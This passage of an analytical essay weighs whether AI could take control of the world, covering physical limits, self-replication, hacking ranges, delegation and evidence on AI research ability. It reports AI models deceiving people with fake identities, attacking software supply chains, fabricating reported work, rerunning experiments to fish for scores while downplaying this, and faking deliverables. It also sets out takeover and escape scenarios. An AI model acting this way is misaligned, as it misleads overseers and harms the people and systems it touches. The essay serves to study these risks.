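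People learn business and politics by practising them, while an AI does most of its learning in a data centre. This is one reason to doubt that superior intelligence would be enough to take control. But in Patel's summary, Christiano thinks a system trained entirely in a data centre could still have abilities that left humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is some evidence that a small group with better technology and planning can defeat a much larger society, though it is hard to interpret. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he had overthrown the Aztec empire. His skill would not have been enough without tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox, which killed many of the people defending the capital. But he arrived with no allies in Mexico and found them there,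 which is roughly what an AI would have to do.

### Slow machinery

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that there was an 80 to 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years. But he doubts that it could take over overnight, because connecting AI to the physical world means replacing machinery and building infrastructure, which takes decades. In a factory without robots, for example, an AI could control only the computers and whatever the workers agreed to do.

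This argument is good against a sudden takeover but much weaker against a slow one, because companies are replacing the machinery anyway. It also assumes that an AI would need its own machines, when it might be able to use other people's computers, or the people themselves.

### Copying itself

Owners can switch off an AI that runs in one data centre, but an AI with copies all over the world would be much harder to stop. According to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026), Anthropic said in October that models might be only months away from being able to spread to household devices such as smart ovens and televisions.

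The main obstacle to running an advanced AI on household devices is that the most capable models need far more memory and computing power than something like an oven has. An AI might still use such devices in an attack, but the model itself would probably have to run on much larger machines. The owners of those machines pay for the electricity and may notice that somebody else is using them.

Even if an AI did escape, its copies would survive only if they spread faster than people removed them. Suppose each copy makes an average of 1.2 new ones before somebody finds and deletes it. After 20 rounds, one copy has become about 38. If defenders get quicker and the average falls to 0.8, 100 copies dwindle to about one in 20 rounds. A fairly small improvement on either side can therefore decide whether the copies multiply or die out.

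Amodei fears that AI will soon have the advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents about as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. He wrote that the agents' limited abilities were the reason the Hugging Face attack wasn't worse, though it would be easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and cost little.

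Amodei doesn't usually predict doom, and in January he had used *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to urge people to avoid "doomerism". But here he was describing a worry rather than making a forecast, and the period he named doesn't end until September 2027. Hundreds of billions of dollars is also less than the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise. An AI that had hijacked the internet could do terrible damage without being able to govern anyone. People could disconnect their machines and rebuild them, though this would be very painful for the hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on the internet.

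### How good are models at breaking in?

The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The designers of the hardest, Zero Energy, considered how attackers might get in and had the security reviewed, according to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They did not plant a way in for the models to find.

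Two OpenAI models got in anyway. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

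The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe the versions that the public can use. No security team was trying to stop the attack, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute also pointed out in April, when it described its earlier ranges, that models weren't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts.

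The missing safeguards matter most for the risk of criminals using the public version. They are less reassuring about takeover, because an AI could escape from a laboratory that was running it without safeguards. For takeover, the missing security team matters more, because an AI trying to keep control would have to hold on while people looked for it, cut off its access and repaired the damage, whereas a thief may need access to a network for only an hour. Zero Energy shows that models can break into a well-designed network when nobody is actively defending it, but provides almost no evidence about what happens when people are.

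Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how often two models succeeded at finding and using previously unknown flaws:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, but it failed every challenge at the highest level, elite. It also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not be a good measure of what is difficult for an AI. The success rate on the hard challenges more than doubled from one model to the next, so it isn't safe to assume that later models will also fail the elite ones.

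### Money

An AI with money could pay for computing power and for people's work, but Grace pointed out that its owners would probably keep whatever it earned. Others reply that an AI could steal the resources it lacked. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes, RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) suggests that an AI might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed.

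Large-scale theft is possible. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. But North Korea is still poor and isolated, so even very successful theft doesn't bring anything like control of the world. Theft also makes enemies, who try to trace the money and stop the thief from spending it.

Dean Ball thinks an AI seeking power would be more likely to make itself useful than to start a violent uprising. He told Wiblin that the most successful conquerors of the modern era were corporations, which gained their power by creating economic value. An AI that grew powerful this way could still be a threat, because it would have less need to hide and its customers would want it to continue. Anyone who tried to shut it down would have to explain to them why they should give up something that was making them richer.

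Dean Ball said it would be "a really big problem for us" if OpenAI were worth something like $50 trillion. He compared this with South Korea, where by his rough figures 30 families own companies that account for 60 per cent of the economy. He was talking about the power of companies and their owners, but if AI systems made most of a company's decisions, it might be hard to say whether the owners or the AI had that power.

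### Working through people

An AI without a body could still act in the physical world if it can persuade people to act for it. There is already some evidence that models will try to deceive people when it helps with a task. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects in 29.2 per cent of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities to get malicious code into the projects. These tests involved no real systems, but in an earlier test Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to deceive a real developer.

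Getting one person to approve a piece of code is much easier than getting thousands of people to help with a takeover. A conspiracy becomes harder to hide as it grows. If an AI had 50 human helpers and each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 92 per cent. This assumes the helpers decide independently, but in practice one person's report might prompt others to come forward.

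The usual reply is that an AI's human helpers wouldn't have to know what they were helping with. A courier who delivers a package and an accountant who sets up a company may both think they are working for an ordinary client. This works best while the jobs look harmless. It would be much harder to get an army to fight, or a factory to make weapons, without anyone asking who had given the orders. For tasks like these, an AI would need people who knowingly obeyed it, or an institution that had already agreed to follow its instructions.

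### Killing everyone is a different task

An AI could take control without killing everyone, though people often treat takeover and extinction as the same thing. "Disempowerment" can mean several things, which differ in severity. In the mildest case, AI systems might become more powerful than people while people could still do everything they do now. In a more serious case, people might live comfortably but be unable to change who makes the important decisions, like the subjects of a generous dictator. That would already be enough for a takeover. In the most severe case, people might be unable to protect their own food supply or safety.

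A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, looked only at extinction. Its leader, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

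Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons alone probably wouldn't cause human extinction. All of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would be too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and some people would survive the nuclear winter. Disease was a more plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, although making enough of certain much stronger greenhouse gases could leave the Earth uninhabitable.

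The researchers did not quite confirm their hypothesis. They found that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but they could not rule it out. They thought an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and the ability to carry on without people. Vermeer said it was plausible that somebody would create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He opposed halting AI development because people would lose its benefits, but supported AI safety research.

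The study is good evidence against the idea that a superintelligence could kill everyone easily, at least by these methods. It supports Marcus's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't explained how everyone would die. But the team examined only three threats, and a superintelligence might think of others. They also did not estimate the probability that an AI would acquire the four things on their list, so we can't use their results to estimate how likely extinction is.

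The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, makes a more important objection in its reply to RAND. It argues that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the rest of the Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, then surrendered. The group argues that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any method and with no time limit.

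The Rotterdam example shows that takeover requires much less killing than extinction does. But it doesn't show that an AI could frighten a country into surrender, because Germany already had an army inside the Netherlands. One commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's reply objected that the reply had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is true, but it also means the study is little help in judging whether AI could take over.

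RAND's four requirements look quite different for an AI that wants control:

| Requirement | To cause extinction | To take control |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Kill everyone | Decide what happens |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every community | Enough to make resistance fail |
| Human help | Secret help until people are no longer needed | Lasting cooperation, possibly in the open |
| Life without people | Essential | Unnecessary |

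In one way, taking control would be harder than killing everyone, because an AI that left people alive would have to prevent them from taking back control, possibly for centuries. The Dutch regained their independence in 1945 because foreign armies defeated Germany. But if AI systems controlled every country, no outside force would be left to help.

### Power that people hand over

An AI's lack of physical power is the strongest argument against takeover, but it might not prevent one, because many powerful people don't have much physical power either. A president commands an army because soldiers follow orders, and a chief executive can close a factory by sending an email. An AI could get the same kind of power if people gave it the job of making decisions and got used to carrying them out.

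Suppose an electricity company lets an AI decide which power stations should run. The AI does this well, so the company also lets it order repairs and hire contractors. After ten years, most of the engineers who used to do these jobs have retired, and nobody has replaced them. The managers can still switch the AI off, but doing so would cause blackouts. The AI has gained power over the grid without hacking anything or building robots. The company gave it the work and can no longer do that work without it.

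Christiano described a much larger version of this in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", more than ten times the number of humans alive. Together these systems would be much more powerful than humans. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to replace them. He said humans would eventually be unable to reverse the change because nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that did not want it reversed.

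In this scenario, the slow spread of technology is part of how AI takes control, not an obstacle to it. Replacing machinery and reorganising companies may take decades, but each step gives AI systems control of something physical, so they don't have to win a war. The RAND team's findings also suggest that decisions to give AI control matter. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team found AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but that it could cause great devastation if it were programmed to do so and had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

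Delegation is not by itself a takeover, since people would still be in charge of 100 billion obedient AI systems. For Christiano's scenario to be a takeover, the systems must also have goals that people don't share, and enough of them must resist correction at the same time. The theorems and experiments have not settled whether this would happen. People could also gradually become powerless without any AI trying to take power from them.

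People can decide how much to delegate to AI, and some of the most dangerous powers may be among the last they hand over. Dean Ball expects governments to adopt AI slowly because of their rules on budgets, records and buying equipment. He worries that the American military is adopting it too slowly rather than too fast, and thinks keeping humans in charge of automated weapons is the most promising subject for international agreement. But governments, like companies, might delegate much faster if they thought their rivals were gaining an advantage.

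Much therefore depends on whether people can still take back the power they have given AI. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and the electricity company in the example could practise running the grid without its AI. If the engineers managed it, the company would know that it could still overrule the AI. If they couldn't, it would be better to find out during a planned exercise than after the AI had stopped following instructions.

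## Whether AI is being overestimated or underestimated

How much authority people should give AI depends partly on how good it is, and each side in the takeover dispute accuses the other of misjudging this. Part of the trouble is that "good" can refer to what AI can do at its best, how reliably it does ordinary work, or how fast it is improving. By the end of 2026, AI was helping to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet the best agent still failed most of the jobs in a sample of freelance work. The same person can therefore underestimate AI's ability in mathematics and overestimate its ability to do an ordinary job. Well-informed forecasts of when AI would match human experts at nearly everything also differed by more than ten years.

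### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. A known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far off that estimate can be. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

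Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than as an ordinary paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which explains how volunteers checked it. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts had already vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

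A very good mathematician and an AI produced this result together, so it is less clear what the AI could have done alone. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is also close to useless as an explanation, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

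OpenAI had already solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries the same million-dollar prize as the Riemann hypothesis. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, but the Riemann proof overshadowed it. Anyone who thought in 2025 that language models could only rearrange what people had already worked out was underestimating them.

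### Paid work

The best-known test of AI on ordinary work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis, and half took a person more than 11.5 hours.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still be unprofessional, so the evaluators judge each piece of work as a whole.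 They agree with each other more than 94 per cent of the time.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic published the November figure when it released Fable 5.2. In the same announcement, it reported about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best model was well ahead of the rest.

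Better models explain only part of the rise. By July the testers had added a second agent, which opened the finished files as a demanding client would and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for other models, because its output costs more. A business could do the same, so the scores fairly measure what AI can do with this kind of help, but they don't isolate the improvement in the models.

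The 41.3 per cent figure also doesn't measure the share of remote work that AI can take over. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people, physical work, and anything whose results take time to judge. The index counts every project equally, although half of them cost $200 or less and a few cost thousands. An agent that finished only the cheaper half would score 50 per cent but earn at most about a sixth of the money. The agent also fails nearly six projects in ten, and the client doesn't know in advance which ones.

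Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer and older models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Doing two thirds of a task properly is often much less than two thirds as useful as doing all of it, because somebody has to work out which parts are missing.

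A company's own figures can be just as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They complete 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model efficiently).

### Research papers by AI agents

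Research is the kind of ordinary work that matters most to the takeover argument, because recursive self-improvement requires AI to do it. The best test so far comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long, realistic tasks and studies how they carry them out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model access, plus money for experiments, to answer each question from scratch. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would any conference submission.

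The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other 1, a strong rejection. One reviewer complained that the agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding, after a few methods failed, that no method of that kind could work.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress both reviewers. Their first ideas were also close to those of the human researchers. But they gave up on the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and when the reviews were bad, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit.

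Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and each had spent months answering the same question in a different way. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the researchers, and the result fits their view that AI will remain a normal technology. But the researchers published the reviews, and a second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. The agents' own reviewing program never accepted either paper. The main reason for caution is that both companies have since released better models, which Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested.

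Two larger or stricter tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine leading agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers on scientific questions from American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or reported figures that contradicted its records.

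*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain once Epoch allowed for how slow the model's method was. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, so the behaviour may depend on the task or the model.

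Anyone in 2026 who assumed that an AI able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis could also run a research project on its own would have been badly wrong. They might not have noticed the mistake, because the AI's papers looked like research.

### Why checking matters so much

A proof is much easier to mark than a research paper, which helps explain the difference. Suppose a company has a model attempt a theorem 1,000 times and three attempts succeed. A proof checker finds those three with almost no human effort, and training then makes the model more likely to do whatever produced them. The company can repeat this with thousands of theorems. If the model instead wrote 1,000 research papers that each took two days to mark, one expert would need about eight years to mark them all.

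Fast checking also helps after training, since an agent can keep trying and discard everything that fails. In mathematics, checking has become very fast. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page proof into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook, but the time saved would still be very large if the true total were a tenth of the estimate.

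Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that pure mathematics is the best possible case for AI because a theorem's statement already defines exactly what counts as success. In most jobs, someone has to write that definition, which may take more effort than the work itself. Kruer's example is chip design, where a typical project anecdotally employs about three engineers to specify and test the chip for every one who designs it. If Kruer is right, AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it will do elsewhere.

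AI judgement is not yet good enough to do the marking. The Remote Labor Index tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones, which rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself. Training agents on such marks would teach them to fake pictures, another case of reward hacking.

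The CRUX results are a little more hopeful. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found, although they buried the serious ones among trivial ones. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could bring rapid progress in research, because companies could train models on its verdicts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally reliable.

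Kapoor and colleagues believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. There is clearly a gap, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. On the Remote Labor Index, which needs human judges, the best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. A freelance brief is much more definite than a research question, but anyone who concluded from the first score that AI was hopeless at messy work would soon have been wrong.

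### What a benchmark score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the skill it is supposed to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would have little construct validity, however fairly the examiner marked it.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI benchmarks can have the same weakness. Researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark. They often set the difficulty based on what earlier models could do, so a big improvement on the test may be weak evidence of how the model compares with a person. And companies sometimes train models for a particular test, as a school might coach its pupils for an exam.

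A model can also score well by remembering an answer instead of working it out. Epoch repeated its invention experiment with newer models, whose training data probably included the paper they were supposed to match. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by adapting part of the published method, which its report didn't mention. From the scores alone, the new model would have seemed more inventive. The newer models still didn't fully match the paper, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

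Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose after the testers added a critic, which suggests that a model with poor tools or a small budget will score badly on work it could do under better conditions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes the FrontierML benchmark, which directly tests the effect of budget. It gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to build a model for each of 21 machine learning tasks, and the stronger agents reliably produced better models with more money. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this as a sign that AI can now spend money on improving itself. That is fair for tasks with a score to improve, like those in FrontierML, but it doesn't contradict the CRUX result.

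*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends testing agents in the real world instead of a sealed environment. CRUX's first test, for example, had an agent develop a phone app and publish it in an app store. Such tests are more valid than benchmarks with hundreds of artificial tasks, which measure success rates precisely but on tasks that differ somewhat from real work. Real-world tests are slow and expensive, however, and one app or two research papers can't provide a reliable success rate. Narayanan complains that the public hears about rising benchmark scores and assumes that agents are about to take everyone's job. Real-world tests are a good remedy for that, even though their results are imprecise.

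### The record of past forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The typical superforecaster said 2035 and the typical specialist 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had done it. Both groups had badly underestimated how soon AI would reach this standard, though the specialists came closer.

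Other famous forecasts overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals are still training them. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived years later and in far smaller numbers than he predicted.

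These examples suggest that people underrate what AI will be able to do and overrate how quickly anyone will use it. Hinton's forecast fits this pattern. AI became very good at reading scans, as the Swedish breast cancer trial showed, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals changed slowly. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

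The rule doesn't hold in general. Musk was wrong about capability as well as deployment, since Tesla's cars could not yet drive safely without supervision. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, greatly overestimated capability in 1965 when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Deployment has also sometimes been faster than people expected, as with ChatGPT. And a few memorable mistakes are a poor sample, because people tend to forget the dull forecasts that came true.

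The predictions that CRUX collected before its experiment suggest a better rule, which is that people underestimate AI at tasks with clear results and overestimate it at tasks that need judgement. Nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, which didn't happen. The collaborators also gave the agents a median 30 per cent chance of writing a paper that the experts would at least weakly accept, and neither paper came close. They had underrated the agents at engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, and had probably overrated them at judging which experiments were worth doing. The mathematical Olympiad is like engineering in this respect, while running a hospital department is more like research. People may be making both mistakes because they expect AI's abilities to be more even than they are.

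### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI is speeding up AI research, any estimate of its present abilities will soon be out of date. To find out whether it is, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on the company's models, computing power and staff.

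METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate comes from the company's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that growth in computing power did not explain it.

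This is the best evidence yet that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is less certain than the confidence interval implies. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the remaining evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. If AI improves fastest on such tasks, the index will exaggerate its progress on other tasks.

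Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

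Both companies could be right, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and the other half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, her work takes 60 per cent as long, so she gets through it about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would be only twice as fast. A commenter on a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa found the same limit for the amount of code that researchers would produce. To speed her up further, AI would have to help with the other half of her work, which includes the judgement that the CRUX agents lacked. A company whose researchers spend less time coding, or more time correcting what the AI wrote, would gain less.

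DeepMind's position may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with what the company said a month earlier, unless the effect is very new or he meant something broader.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August. That share doesn't show whether Claude made the company faster, because people might have done the same projects just as quickly. The estimate also relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and AI judges have overrated AI's work before. Asking staff instead is no better. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such things.

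The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it might cross this threshold imminently. Cotra, who had read METR's findings but had not seen the censored evidence, thought the company had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold as early as July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had then was low.

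### Superintelligence in 2027 or full automation in 2040

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply on 10 November. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

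Their main evidence was an estimate, presumably METR's, that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecast is therefore less independent than it seems, and anyone who doubts METR's figure should doubt the forecast too. The same goes for Mowshowitz (2026), who writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and for Cotra, who calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Her extrapolation requires the acceleration to compound. METR saw no obvious obstacle to this over the next year, but that is weak evidence because nobody has observed such a process before.

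Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects automation to take much longer than the AI Futures Project does, gave his forecasts in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. His median date for full automation was 2040, but he also gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His forecast and the AI Futures Project's describe slightly different events, but their probabilities for the next few years differ by a factor of perhaps two or three. Christiano's warning depends on superintelligence coming soon, and even Erdil gives a one-in-five chance to something like it.

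### What would settle it

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. More benchmarks with quick answers won't help much, since AI is already known to be good at those.

Repeating the CRUX experiment with every new generation of models would be more useful. The organisers could hide which papers an AI had written by mixing them with human papers of varying quality on the same questions. This would remove the reviewers' possible bias and show whether AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. If experts began to accept a third of the AI's papers, it would be hard to argue that agents can only do the engineering.

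To measure speed, a company could randomly assign projects to teams using either its newest AI or a version from a year earlier, with the same staffing and computing power, and have outsiders judge what each team achieved. Comparing new AI with old AI, instead of with none, might avoid the problem METR had with programmers who refused to work without AI. The company would need to disclose only a single ratio, not its methods. But it would have to accept slower progress on half of its projects for several months, which is a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors.

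An easier test is to wait and see how Anthropic's rate of progress changes. If AI's contribution to research is compounding, the rate should keep rising, from about twice the old rate to perhaps three or four times by late 2027. If it is still about twice the old rate while Claude leads most of the company's research, then something other than the supply of AI researchers is limiting progress, and Erdil's forecast will look much better than the AI Futures Project's.

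## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against present harm

Governments have to act before anyone knows how capable AI will become. They can protect people from today's faulty systems or take measures that would help only if a takeover is a real danger, but they don't have the money or staff to do everything.

One way to choose is to compare expected losses. A measure against a catastrophe is worth its cost if

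probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and a government is considering a measure that would remove 1 per cent of the risk. The measure would save an average of 80,000 lives if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent (0.001 × 0.01 × 8 billion), and 8 million if the chance is 10 per cent.

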